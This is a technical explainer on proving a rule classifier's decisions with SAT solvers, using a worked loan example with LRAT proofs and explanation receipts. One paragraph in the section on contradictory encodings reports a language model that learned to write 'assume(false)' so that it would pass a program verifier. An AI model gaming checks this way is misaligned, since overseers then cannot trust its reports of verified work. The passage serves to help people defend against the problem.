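# Checking a Learned Rule Classifier's Decision with a SAT Solver: What a Replayable Certificate Proves

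## Rule classifiers, SAT solvers and proofs that can be replayed

A rule classifier is a trained model that assigns a class to an input by applying logical rules to true-or-false features, or by counting how many of its rules apply. Such a model is equivalent to a logical formula, so its decisions can be proved instead of only tested. The proofs come from a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a formula or reports that none exist. A solver can prove that the model assigns a certain class to one input, or to many inputs at once. Modern solvers also write out their proofs, and anyone with a copy can check one years later without running the solver or trusting whoever ran it.

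The idea of providing evidence with an answer applies beyond rule classifiers. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia (2026), in *Certificates in AI*, use the term certifiable machine learning for systems that produce a result with a certificate that others can verify. Rule classifiers are convenient for trying this because they are easy to translate into logic.

### Sets, lists and votes

Rules use yes/no features, so a number such as age must first become one or more yes/no questions ("over 40?"). A literal is a feature or its negation. A rule has the form "if these literals are all true, predict this class", and it fires on an input when all its literals are true for that input.

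A decision set is an unordered collection of rules. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Decision Sets and Lists with SAT*, give a small one, learned from eight items with features A to E, which predicts whether an item has the property H:

- if A, then H
- if not A and not C, then not H
- if not B and C, then H
- if not A and B, then not H

An item with A and C but without B fires two of these rules at once, which is harmless here because both predict H. But in an unordered set, rules for opposite classes can also fire together, or no rule may fire at all. Anyone who wants to certify such a model must first specify what it does in those cases.

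A decision list applies its rules in order, and the first rule that matches an item determines its class. For the same eight items, Yu and colleagues give the list "if A then H; else if B then not H; else if C then H; else not H". The last rule is a default for all remaining items. The list and the set give the same result for every combination of A, B and C. The list is shorter, but its later rules are hard to interpret without the earlier ones, since the rule for C applies only to items that have neither A nor B.

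The older learning methods for sets and lists are greedy and add rules until they have covered the training examples; CN2, from the late 1980s, is the best known. Exact methods look for the smallest model. Yu and colleagues ask a SAT solver whether a decision set of size N can classify all the training data correctly, and raise N by one until the answer is yes. For lists, other researchers have used integer programming and branch-and-bound search. (A solver that helps to train a model in this way proves nothing about the decisions the model later makes.)

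Rules can also vote, and the main example is the Tsetlin machine. In its plain form, described in *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* (2025), each class has its own rules, half of which vote for the class and half against. The Tsetlin machine predicts the class with the highest signed total. Each rule has a small finite-state machine for every literal, with 2N states. The lower N states leave the literal out of the rule and the upper N include it. During training, rewards and penalties move the state up or down.

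Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, start from a variant in which the classes share their rules. Rule *k* carries a weight *w<sub>ik</sub>* for class *i*, and the score of the class is

*v<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>ik</sub> c<sub>k</sub>*,

where *c<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the rule fires and 0 if not. Their models run from 1,000 rules for handwritten digits to 80,000 for attributes of faces. Their contribution is to training, which matters little to a certificate, with one exception: the usual method moves the weights in whole steps, while theirs makes them real numbers. Sums of small integers go into propositional logic fairly easily. Sums of floating-point numbers do not.

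All of this requires a fixed computation that determines whether a rule fires. *RLIE* (2025) uses rules written in ordinary language, and a language model evaluates whether each rule holds for a given case, so there is no small formula to give to a solver.

### From rules to clauses

SAT solvers generally take their input in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause is an "or" of literals. The Tsetlin literature instead uses "clause" for a rule, which is an "and" of literals. Multiplying out brackets converts rules to CNF, but it can produce an enormous number of clauses. For example, if each of twenty rules tests two features that no other rule uses, the statement "at least one of these rules fires" becomes 2<sup>20</sup> clauses, a little over a million.

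The standard remedy is the Tseitin encoding, which gives each rule a name. Let the new variable *r* stand for "the rule *not B and C* fires". Three clauses tie the name to its meaning:

- ¬*r* ∨ ¬B
- ¬*r* ∨ C
- *r* ∨ B ∨ ¬C

The first two clauses allow *r* to be true only if B is false and C is true, and the last makes *r* true whenever both conditions hold. A rule with *m* literals needs *m* + 1 clauses, and the statement about twenty rules now needs 61: three for each rule, plus the clause *r*<sub>1</sub> or *r*<sub>2</sub> or … or *r*<sub>20</sub>. The extra variables do not change the problem, because every input fixes their values.

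The formula for a decision list must also encode the order of the rules. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) state that rule *k* decides when all its own literals are true and every earlier rule has at least one false literal. They trained lists with CN2 on 72 public datasets and got models of up to 2,055 rules, whose formulas had up to 15,340 variables and 3.9 million clauses. The clause counts are on the high side because, to test how far the method would scale, they deliberately chose a bulky encoding of the constraint that each feature takes exactly one value.

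Votes are harder to express in CNF because clauses cannot count directly. A condition that at least, or at most, *k* of a set of literals are true is called a cardinality constraint. The classifier in *BoolXAI* uses local search to find formulas with "at least" and "at most" operators. Kadıoğlu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report there that "at least three of these five" takes 13 clauses over 11 variables. The same condition can be written in ten clauses with no new variables, by requiring at least one true feature among any three of the five. With this method, however, "at least eleven of twenty" would take 184,756 clauses of ten literals each, so encoders for larger votes introduce variables that hold the running count.

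To prove that a model encoded in CNF gives class H on some input, one adds clauses that fix the input and a clause that denies the answer H. If no assignment satisfies the whole formula, the model cannot give any other class for that input.

### What a solver does, and what it leaves behind

A SAT solver's basic step is unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the remaining one must be true, and setting it may leave another clause with only one literal that can be true. In the three clauses above, setting B false and C true leaves only *r* in the last clause, so *r* must be true. The solver guesses a variable's value only when propagation can go no further, and then it propagates again. If all of a clause's literals become false, the solver identifies the choices that caused the conflict, records a new clause that rules out that combination, and backtracks.

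SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves it quickly for every formula. In practice, solvers often do very well. Bright, Keita and Stevens (2025), in *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations*, repeated an exhaustive search that had taken 11,700 hours of processor time in 2010. Their solver finished in under two hours on a desktop machine. They think newer hardware explains only part of the speedup.

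A SAT solver's two possible answers come with different evidence. When the answer is "satisfiable", the solver returns the assignment it found, which can be confirmed in one pass through the clauses. As Philipp (2026) stresses in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a bare "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to check, so a wrong one gives false assurance when assurance was the purpose of the check. For a classifier, a satisfying assignment is a counterexample, an input on which the claim fails, and anyone can run the model on it. But a confirmed claim always rests on an "unsatisfiable" answer, and trying every input instead is infeasible because a model with 100 binary features has about 10<sup>30</sup> of them.

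So the solver has to write a proof, usually in the DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology) format. Each line of the proof adds a clause to the formula or deletes one, and the proof ends by adding the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. To check an added clause, the proof checker assumes that the clause is false and propagates. If that leads to a contradiction, the clause follows from the existing clauses. DRAT also allows some clauses that do not follow, provided that adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Deletions save time and memory, and are safe without a check.

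The expensive part is finding the clauses that propagate. According to Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, a single added clause may call for thousands of propagations. Their LRAT format removes the search by listing, with each step, the clauses to use and the order to use them in. Philipp has a compact example with four clauses:

1. *x* ∨ *y*
2. *x* ∨ ¬*y*
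3. ¬*x* ∨ *y*
4. ¬*x* ∨ ¬*y*

Step 5 of the proof adds the clause *x*, with the hint "1, 2". If *x* is false, clause 1 makes *y* true, and clause 2 then fails. Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes *x* true, clause 3 then makes *y* true, and clause 4 fails. A program that replays the proof looks up the hinted clauses and confirms what they force. It needs none of the solver's heuristics for guessing and learning. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues could therefore build LRAT checkers in two theorem-proving systems, Coq and ACL2, with machine-checked proofs that any refutation the checkers accept is valid. State-of-the-art solvers are still too complicated to verify this way.

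In 2016 the same researchers thought that having solvers write LRAT directly would take too much time and memory, so they had a separate tool convert DRAT proofs to LRAT. But the solver CaDiCaL has written LRAT itself since version 1.7.0, and *Happy Ending* (2024), a computer-assisted proof in geometry, fed CaDiCaL's output directly into a verified checker while the solver ran, with little slowdown. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) notes in its history of the formats that checking can now even be faster than solving.

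### Receipts and the claims they carry

After a run, the problem, the answer and the proof can be stored, and a third party can verify them at any time without access to the solver. Bjørner, Heule and colleagues count this auditability among the benefits of proof-writing solvers in *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, their account of a June 2025 seminar. They also stress that the proof guarantees the answer, not the program. If the checker is sound, which Philipp found is not always the case, a proof that passes the check establishes the answer even if the solver has bugs elsewhere or the hardware malfunctioned during the run.

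For a classifier's decision the bundle has to be somewhat larger, because the "problem" in this sense is a formula, while the person who wants the evidence cares about a model. "Receipt" is a handy word for the larger bundle, although not a standard one in the SAT literature. A receipt contains:

- the model, meaning its rules with their order, weights or thresholds
- the input, as a list of feature values
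- the claimed decision, and the range of inputs for which someone claims it
- the formula, with a key that matches its variables to features and rules
- the proof of unsatisfiability

The proof checker reads only the last two. The others let the recipient rebuild the formula from the model and compare it with the one used in the proof, because the checker also accepts a valid proof about the wrong formula. Bright and colleagues make the same reservation about their work on Latin squares, where the encoding must be trusted even though the solver need not be.

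Receipts can carry claims of very different reach. The counts in the table are for a model with 100 true/false features.

| Claim | Inputs it ranges over | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Point claim | This one input | 1 |
| Neighbourhood claim | Every input that differs from this one in at most *k* features | 166,751 for *k* = 3 |
| Sufficient reason | Every input that shares a chosen set of feature values with this one | about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> with five values fixed |
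| Whole-model claim | Every possible input | about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

The decision set for H illustrates all four claims. The point claim is that the model predicts H for the item with A and C but without B. The neighbourhood claim holds for one flip, because the rule "not B and C" still fires even if the item loses A. It fails for two flips, because an item that loses A and gains B gets "not H". Having A is a sufficient reason for H by itself, and so is lacking B while having C. A useful whole-model claim for any decision set is that every input fires at least one rule and no input fires rules for both classes. This set meets both conditions.

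Sufficient reasons have a precise definition, which Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give in logical form. For an input **v** with class *c*, a set *S* of features is sufficient if

for every input **x**: if *x<sub>j</sub>* = *v<sub>j</sub>* for all *j* in *S*, then the model gives class *c* on **x**.

When no feature can leave *S* without breaking this, they speak of an abductive explanation.

In the formula, the first three claims differ only in the clauses that restrict the input. A point claim has a one-literal clause for every feature, and a sufficient reason keeps only those for the features in *S*. A neighbourhood claim replaces the one-literal clauses with a cardinality constraint on the number of flips. A whole-model claim doesn't restrict the input, and it negates the stated property instead of a class. These claims can differ greatly in how much computation they need. When every feature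 is fixed, propagation alone evaluates the rules much as the model would, and anyone who has the model could settle a point claim by running it. When some features are free, the solver may have to search. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can decide for every decision list whether a given set of values is sufficient.

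## One decision of a small rule set, checked from start to finish

A fictitious lender decides on loans with a model that has four features and two rules. The features are *a* (the applicant has a stable income), *b* (a prior default), *c* (collateral) and *d* (high debt). The rules are:

- *r*<sub>1</sub>: if *a* and not *b*, approve
- *r*<sub>2</sub>: if *c* and not *d*, approve

Both rules predict approval, so they cannot conflict, and the model refuses by default anyone for whom neither rule fires. Yu and colleagues see a drawback in models of this form, because explaining a refusal requires negating every rule. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) note in *Interpretable DNFs* that an approval is easier to explain, because one rule that fires is enough. They treat such a model as a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "ands".

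The applicant has a stable income, no prior default, no collateral and high debt. Rule *r*<sub>1</sub> fires, and the model approves the loan. The receipt has to prove this approval.

### The fourteen clauses

Let *y* stand for approval. The Tseitin encoding gives three clauses for each rule and three more for *y*. Four one-literal clauses then fix the applicant's feature values, and a last clause sets *y* to false.

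| No. | Clause | Meaning | Line in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬*r*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *a* | *r*<sub>1</sub> needs a stable income | `-5 1 0` |
| 2 | ¬*r*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*b* | *r*<sub>1</sub> needs a record without default | `-5 -2 0` |
| 3 | *r*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*a* ∨ *b* | the two together make *r*<sub>1</sub> fire | `5 -1 2 0` |
| 4 | ¬*r*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *c* | *r*<sub>2</sub> needs collateral | `-6 3 0` |
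| 5 | ¬*r*<sub>2</sub> ∨ ¬*d* | *r*<sub>2</sub> needs the absence of high debt | `-6 -4 0` |
| 6 | *r*<sub>2</sub> ∨ ¬*c* ∨ *d* | the two together make *r*<sub>2</sub> fire | `6 -3 4 0` |
| 7 | ¬*y* ∨ *r*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *r*<sub>2</sub> | approval needs a rule that fires | `-7 5 6 0` |
| 8 | *y* ∨ ¬*r*<sub>1</sub> | *r*<sub>1</sub> is enough for approval | `7 -5 0` |
| 9 | *y* ∨ ¬*r*<sub>2</sub> | *r*<sub>2</sub> is enough for approval | `7 -6 0` |
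| 10 | *a* | stable income | `1 0` |
| 11 | ¬*b* | no prior default | `-2 0` |
| 12 | ¬*c* | no collateral | `-3 0` |
| 13 | *d* | high debt | `4 0` |
| 14 | ¬*y* | denial of the claim | `-7 0` |

The last column is in DIMACS notation, the plain-text form that solvers read. A positive integer stands for a variable, a minus sign negates it, and a 0 ends the clause (Darbari, Fischer and Marques-Silva, *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving*, 2009). Variables 1 to 4 are *a* to *d*, 5 and 6 are *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, and 7 is *y*. Clauses 1 to 9 are the model and stay the same for every applicant.

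Unit propagation finds the conflict without guessing. Clauses 10 and 11 make *a* true and *b* false, which leaves *r*<sub>1</sub> as the only literal of clause 3 that can still be true, so *r*<sub>1</sub> must be true. Clause 14 makes *y* false, so both literals of clause 8 are false. No assignment satisfies all fourteen clauses, so any assignment that satisfies the first thirteen must make *y* true.

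### A proof in one line

In LRAT, the proof format with hints, the whole argument fits on one line:

`15 0 10 11 3 14 8 0`

| Number | Reading |
|---|---|
| 15 | the number of the new clause |
| 0 | end of the new clause's literals; it has none, so it is the empty clause |
| 10 | by clause 10, *a* is true |
| 11 | by clause 11, *b* is false |
| 3 | by clause 3, *r*<sub>1</sub> is true |
| 14 | by clause 14, *y* is false |
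| 8 | clause 8 has no literal left that could be true: contradiction |
| 0 | end of the hints |

*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) gives the rule for reading hints. When the checker reaches a hinted clause, the clause must have exactly one literal still open, or none if it is the last. The order therefore matters. If the 3 moves to the front, the check fails because clause 3 then has three open literals. Other orders work, such as `15 0 14 8 10 11 3 0`, which starts from the denial and ends with clause 3.

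A solver could also take two steps, `15 5 0 10 11 3 0` and then `16 0 15 14 8 0`. In the first line, the 5 comes before the first 0, so it is a variable, and the line adds the clause *r*<sub>1</sub>. The numbers between the two 0s refer to clauses. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues print a proof that ends similarly, with `13 0 11 12 2 4 5 0`, where 11 and 12 are clauses the proof added earlier. Their formula has eight clauses of three literals each, so propagation has nothing to start from until the proof has added shorter clauses.

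The line for the loan uses five of the fourteen clauses, and the checker ignores the rest. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* points out that checking with hints of this kind takes time proportional to the size of the hints. The line omits clauses 12 and 13, so collateral and debt made no difference to this approval. The search for minimal reasons starts from omissions like these.

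The line also refers to the formula's clauses by number instead of repeating them. Darbari and colleagues worked with an older kind of proof, from the solver PicoSAT, that copies the input clauses it uses. A checker then has to confirm that the copied clauses occur in the formula, and as far as Darbari and colleagues knew in 2009, most checkers did not. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues kept the original clauses out of LRAT to avoid this check. The numbers refer to positions in the formula file, so a receipt must preserve the order of its clauses. If clauses 3 and 6 changed places, the line above would fail.

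A failed check is not evidence that the model refused the loan. Darbari and colleagues list three possible causes: the formula is satisfiable after all, the proof contains an error, or the proof isn't in the form the checker expects. Only the first counts against the claim itself.

A refusal usually needs a longer proof than an approval, because it must show that no rule fires, while an approval needs only one rule that does, however many rules the model has. Suppose the same applicant had a prior default. Clause 11 becomes *b*, and clause 14, which negates the claim being proved, becomes *y* because the claim is now a refusal. The proof is `15 0 11 2 12 4 14 7 0`. It uses the default to rule out *r*<sub>1</sub> and the missing collateral to rule out *r*<sub>2</sub>, which, together with clause 14, makes clause 7 false. For a model with 2,000 rules, a refusal could need about 4,000 hints,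 which a computer can still check quickly.

### When the encoding contradicts itself

The proof shows that the fourteen clauses cannot all hold together. This supports the approval only if the first thirteen can hold together. If they cannot, the formula is unsatisfiable whatever clause 14 contains, so every decision can be vacuously "proved".

A single missing minus sign in the encoding can make both approval and refusal provable for the same applicant. Suppose the encoder writes clause 2 as `-5 2 0`, which means ¬*r*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *b*. For this applicant, clause 3 still makes *r*<sub>1</sub> true, which now violates clause 2. The line `15 0 10 11 3 2 0` is then a valid refutation that does not use clause 14, so it works equally well as a proof of approval and as a proof of refusal. The original line also passes because it does not use clause 2, so a recipient who replays only that line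 will not notice the error. Testing the formula on an applicant without a stable income would not reveal it either, because the faulty clause causes a contradiction only for people with a stable income and no default, who are exactly the people *r*<sub>1</sub> should approve.

Contradictions can also come from the input. Encoders often add clauses that prevent incompatible features, such as two age brackets, from both being true. If a clerk ticks both brackets, the formula becomes unsatisfiable, and a solver will certify any decision for that applicant.

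Software verification has the same weakness, and some AI systems have learned to exploit it. Philipp cites a research pipeline in which a language model, rewarded for passing a program verifier, learned to write "assume(false)". That assumption can never hold, so everything the verifier has to prove follows from it immediately. People who write encodings may have similar incentives if they only have to produce a passing receipt.

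So the receipt needs a second part, which is an assignment that satisfies clauses 1 to 13 with *y* true:

*a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0, *d* = 1, *r*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *r*<sub>2</sub> = 0, *y* = 1

To test it, one looks for a true literal in each clause:

- *a* is true, which satisfies clauses 1 and 10
- *b* is false, which satisfies clauses 2 and 11
- *c* is false, which satisfies clauses 6 and 12
- *d* is true, which satisfies clause 13
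- *r*<sub>1</sub> is true, which satisfies clauses 3 and 7
- *r*<sub>2</sub> is false, which satisfies clauses 4 and 5
- *y* is true, which satisfies clauses 8 and 9

The test fails with the faulty clause 2 because ¬*r*<sub>1</sub> and *b* are both false. No other assignment would pass either. The assignment takes almost no computation to produce because it records the model's run, in which *r*<sub>1</sub> fired, *r*<sub>2</sub> did not, and the applicant got the loan.

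The two parts catch opposite mistakes. If the encoder omits a clause that the proof needs, the proof fails. Without clause 3, for instance, an assignment with *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and *y* all false satisfies all the remaining clauses. If the encoder adds a clause that rules out the applicant, there is no satisfying assignment. A receipt that passes both checks shows that the formula allows exactly one output for this input, which is approval.

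A single satisfying assignment is not enough for a claim about many inputs. For example, the claim that the lender never approves anyone with neither a prior default nor collateral is false, because the applicant above is a counterexample. But the formula with the faulty clause 2 has no satisfying assignment for anyone with a stable income and no default, so the claim gets a valid proof. In the proof, *b* is false, so *r*<sub>1</sub> is false; *c* is false, so *r*<sub>2</sub> is false; and clause 7 then rules out approval. The formula also has a satisfying assignment, namely a person without a stable income who is refused, so both checks pass even though the claim is false. Such claims require showing that every input in the range has a satisfying assignment. A correct Tseitin encoding guarantees this, because every input fixes the values of the new variables.

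### Compared with running the model again

Unit propagation alone can check a point claim, so the solver never has to search. A few lines of ordinary code can evaluate the rules just as well, in time proportional to the rules' total length.

The receipt lets an auditor check the decision without relying on the lender's software. To rerun the decision, the auditor would need a version of the lender's program that still runs, and would have to trust it. With the receipt, the auditor can instead use a general-purpose checker that other people wrote and verified. The same checker works for any rule classifier, and for problems in hardware design or mathematics.

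Heule, Hunt and Kaufmann (2017), in *Certifying SAT Proofs*, propose a similar approach for software in general. Developers would have a system write out its reasons for each result, so that others could confirm individual runs by proof, instead of trying to verify the whole live system as it keeps changing. They think the best candidates are tools whose results can be checked in a fraction of the time it takes to find them. The loan decision is a poor candidate by that standard, since finding it is as quick as checking it.

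The encoder is another difficulty because it is about as complicated as the code that evaluates the rules, and an error in it can be just as harmful. An auditor who distrusts the lender's software could reasonably write a new evaluator for the two rules and skip the SAT solver and certificate. For a claim about a single input, a certificate offers the small advantage of a fixed format and a checker that someone has already verified. The advantage is larger when the claim covers more inputs than anyone could run.

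### Claims about every applicant

With four features there are only sixteen possible applicants, and the lender's rules approve seven of them. Anyone can check a claim about the whole model by listing all sixteen, but listing every possible applicant is infeasible with a hundred features.

Deciding whether a rule set approves every applicant is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class coNP. These are the problems where a "no" answer has short evidence, whereas in NP a "yes" does. Here the evidence for a "no" is one refused applicant. The problem is this hard because checking whether a CNF formula is unsatisfiable can be turned into a question about rules. Each clause becomes a rule that approves an applicant when all the clause's literals are false, so *x* ∨ ¬*y* becomes "if *x* is false and *y* is true, approve". An applicant whom no rule approves is an assignment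 that satisfies every clause, so the rules approve everyone exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

A rule set that approves everyone is a tautology, a formula true under every assignment. Cook showed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* that a machine able to recognise tautologies instantly could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt, no proof format has a short proof for every tautology.

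The proof for the loan is nineteen characters long. The proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, a result about colouring whole numbers, has about a trillion added clauses and takes up 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues report that checking it took 13,000 hours of processor time. Szeider re-solved another large mathematical problem and passed 174 terabytes of proof to a checker as the solver produced it, without storing any. Proofs for rule classifiers of ordinary size are much smaller, and worst-case hardness does not make every model hard. But the length of a whole-model proof is difficult to predict, while a point claim always has a short proof.

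Some claims about all applicants are easy to check even for large rule sets. For example, these rules break the policy "The lender never approves anyone with a prior default", and one can show this by checking each rule separately to see whether it can fire when *b* is true. Claims about refusals are harder to check because no single rule stands for a refusal. One could write out rules for refusal too, but there may be far too many. Cooper and colleagues give the example of *k* rules with *k* literals each, all on different features. Any set of rules for the opposite class then needs at least *k<sup>k</sup>* rules, which is ten billion when *k* is ten.

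Decision trees do not have this problem. Every applicant follows one path to one leaf, so swapping the labels on the leaves gives a tree of the same size for the opposite class. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares trees with six other kinds of model on nine tasks, such as finding a sufficient reason or deciding whether a class depends on a given feature. All nine tasks are tractable for decision trees but NP-hard for DNF rule sets, decision lists, random forests and binarized neural networks.

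In one of their examples, a model that approves a loan applicant without a high income should not refuse the same applicant when the income rises. The fictitious lender's model meets the corresponding condition for stable income (*a*). Because *a* appears in its rules only without negation, gaining a stable income can never turn an approval into a refusal. If a feature appears both with and without negation, reading the rules may not be enough to tell whether the condition holds, and a solver may have to search for a counterexample.

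### What the receipt proves about the loan

The two-part receipt proves that the formula in the file gives approval for the input in the file. It does not prove that the formula represents the lender's rules. Suppose the encoder had dropped "not *b*" from *r*<sub>1</sub> throughout, so that a stable income was enough for approval regardless of prior defaults. This applicant would still get the loan, and a new proof and a new assignment would both pass, even though the formula no longer matched the lender's rules.

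Mistakes of this kind are easy to make, even in work on certified solving. Darbari and colleagues print their example formula with "and" and "or" exchanged. They call it unsatisfiable, but as printed it is true under every assignment. The clauses they list below it are unsatisfiable, and their proof is correct for those clauses, so no proof checker could have detected the difference.

For the loan, a recipient can compare the fourteen lines with the rules by eye. For larger models, the checker that Heule and colleagues built helps by printing the formula it verified, which a standard file-comparison program can compare with the original. This guards against a checker that misreads its input file, but not against a faulty encoder.

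Szeider recommends writing the encoder in a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks proofs with a small trusted kernel, and proving there that if the encoder's output is unsatisfiable, the intended statement is true. *A Lean-Certified Proof of K<sub>8</sub>(4, 2) = 23* (2026), a result about codes, follows a similar plan with two stored formulas of more than 10,000 clauses each. Lean checks a proof that each stored formula is identical to one built inside Lean, so nobody has to trust the program that generated the files. The same approach would work for a rule set, and people would then have to read only the rules, the input and the claim.

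They would still have to judge whether the rules are any good. The receipt contains no evidence on whether a lender should overlook high debt because an applicant's income is stable, or on how often such applicants repay. It also doesn't show that the lender's system used these rules on the day of the decision. That would require separate proof of which model ran.

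## Which features were enough for the decision

The proof for the loan uses only two of the applicant's four feature values, stable income and no default, so it also holds for anyone else with those two values, whatever their collateral and debt. The applicant can learn from the proof that these two values were enough for approval, which the approval alone doesn't show.

Popular explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME score each feature by its importance to a decision. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, an invited talk at the SAT 2026 conference, Marques-Silva (2026) argues that such methods offer no formal guarantees and can produce wrong results. Logic-based methods instead return a set of features and a statement about that set that is either true or false of the model.

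There are two kinds of statement. Let **v** be the input to explain. An abductive explanation, which is a sufficient reason *X* from which no feature can be dropped, answers the question "why this class?". A contrastive explanation answers "why not another class?". It is a set *Y* of features such that

there is an input **x** with *x<sub>j</sub>* = *v<sub>j</sub>* for all *j* outside *Y*, to which the model gives a different class,

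and no smaller set inside *Y* will do. An abductive explanation makes a claim about every input that shares the values in *X*, so it needs a proof. A contrastive explanation claims only that a certain input exists, so one example is enough to show that changing *Y* can flip the class.

For the approved applicant, the only abductive explanation is {*a*, *b*}, the stable income and the lack of a default. The contrastive explanations are {*a*} and {*b*}, because either losing the stable income or having a default would have led to a refusal. Changing the collateral, the debt or both would have made no difference.

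In this case the abductive explanation matches the rule that fired, but it doesn't always. When all rules predict the same class, the literals of a rule that fires are always sufficient but may not be minimal. If the lender's training algorithm had also produced the rule "if *a* and *b*, approve", a stable income would be enough for approval by itself, even though both rules that mention it also test for a default.

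### Dropping features one at a time

Marques-Silva links both kinds of explanation to older work on unsatisfiable formulas. The clauses of a point claim consist of a background, which encodes the model and the denial of its decision, and soft clauses, which encode the input's feature values. Together they are unsatisfiable. A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of soft clauses that contradicts the background, but no longer does if any one of them is removed. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a minimal set of soft clauses whose removal makes the remaining clauses satisfiable. The features in a MUS form an abductive explanation, and those in an MCS form a contrastive one. Existing algorithms for finding these subsets therefore also work for classifiers.

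*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) gives pseudocode for the deletion algorithm, one of the simplest ways to find features that were enough for the decision. The algorithm starts with all features fixed at the input's values. It then frees one feature at a time and uses the solver to check whether the model can now give another class. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again.

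| Feature tested | Values still fixed | Solver's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* = 0, *c* = 0, *d* = 1 | satisfiable, with a refusal at *a* = 0 | keep *a* |
| *b* | *a* = 1, *c* = 0, *d* = 1 | satisfiable, with a refusal at *b* = 1 | keep *b* |
| *c* | *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *d* = 1 | unsatisfiable | drop *c* |
| *d* | *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | unsatisfiable | drop *d* |

One pass over the features is enough. The solver found the refusal at *a* = 0 while *c* and *d* were still fixed. Freeing them later only adds inputs to check, so the refusal remains and *a* doesn't need a second test.

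The algorithm calls the solver once per feature, but it can skip some calls if the solver reports which soft clauses it used in a refutation, because the algorithm can then drop all the others at once. The loan's original proof omits *c* and *d*, which leaves only *a* and *b* to test. Izza and colleagues also mention two other MUS algorithms, QuickXplain and Progression, that sometimes need fewer calls.

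When there are several abductive explanations, the order in which the features are tested determines which one is found. Suppose again that the applicant had a prior default, so the model refuses the loan. The default blocks *r*<sub>1</sub>, and either the missing collateral or the high debt is enough to block *r*<sub>2</sub>. Testing the features from *a* to *d* gives {*b*, *d*}, while testing them from *d* to *a* gives {*b*, *c*}. A lender who controls the order can choose whether to tell the applicant about the debt or the collateral, and either explanation comes with a valid proof.

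### How the two kinds determine each other

The table gives all explanations for three applicants with a stable income.

| Applicant | Decision | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| no default, no collateral, high debt | approve | {*a*, *b*} | {*a*}, {*b*} |
| default, no collateral, high debt | refuse | {*b*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} | {*b*}, {*c*, *d*} |
| no default, collateral, no high debt | approve | {*a*, *b*}, {*c*, *d*} | {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *d*}, {*b*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*} |

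In every row, each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with each contrastive explanation. If an abductive explanation *X* and a contrastive explanation *Y* had no feature in common, some input would match **v** on every feature in *X* but get a different class, so *X* would not be sufficient.

A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. Building on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems, researchers have shown that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Anyone with a complete list of one kind can therefore compute the other without querying the model. A feature missing from every explanation of one kind is also missing from every explanation of the other, as stable income is for the refused applicant in the table.

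The two lists can differ greatly in length. If there are ten approval rules, each with two features that no other rule uses, an applicant can fail all twenty conditions. An abductive explanation of the refusal needs one failed condition from each rule, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 of them. There are only ten contrastive explanations, one for each rule the applicant could have met. The contrastive list is more useful to someone who wants to know how to get the loan next time. The size of its smallest set is also the minimum number of flips needed to change the decision, which measures robustness.

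### The receipt for an explanation

A receipt for {*a*, *b*} needs one proof and two counterexamples. The proof shows that the two values are sufficient. Its formula leaves out the clauses that fix *c* and *d*, so the denial becomes clause 12 instead of 14, and the proof line becomes `13 0 10 11 3 12 8 0`. The counterexamples show that the explanation is minimal. They are the two refusals that the deletion algorithm found, one for each feature it kept, and the recipient can check them by running the model on them.

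These two counterexamples also prove that {*a*, *b*} is the only abductive explanation, because each differs from the applicant in just one feature, and any sufficient set must contain that feature. Counterexamples don't always prove uniqueness. For the refused applicant, the counterexample showing that *d* can't be dropped from {*b*, *d*} changes the collateral as well as the debt, so it doesn't rule out the alternative {*b*, *c*}.

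A random forest is a model in which many decision trees vote. Izza and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of features is an abductive explanation for a random forest is D<sup>P</sup>-complete. A problem in D<sup>P</sup> combines a question in NP with one in coNP. In the receipt, the evidence for minimality answers the NP question and is always short, with at most one counterexample per feature. The proof of sufficiency answers the coNP question and may be very long.

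For a contrastive explanation, the receipt must contain one input with a different class and, for each feature in the set, a proof that changing only the other features in the set cannot change the class. For the refused applicant and {*c*, *d*}, the input is the same person with collateral and without high debt. The two proofs show that neither collateral alone nor lower debt alone would have changed the decision.

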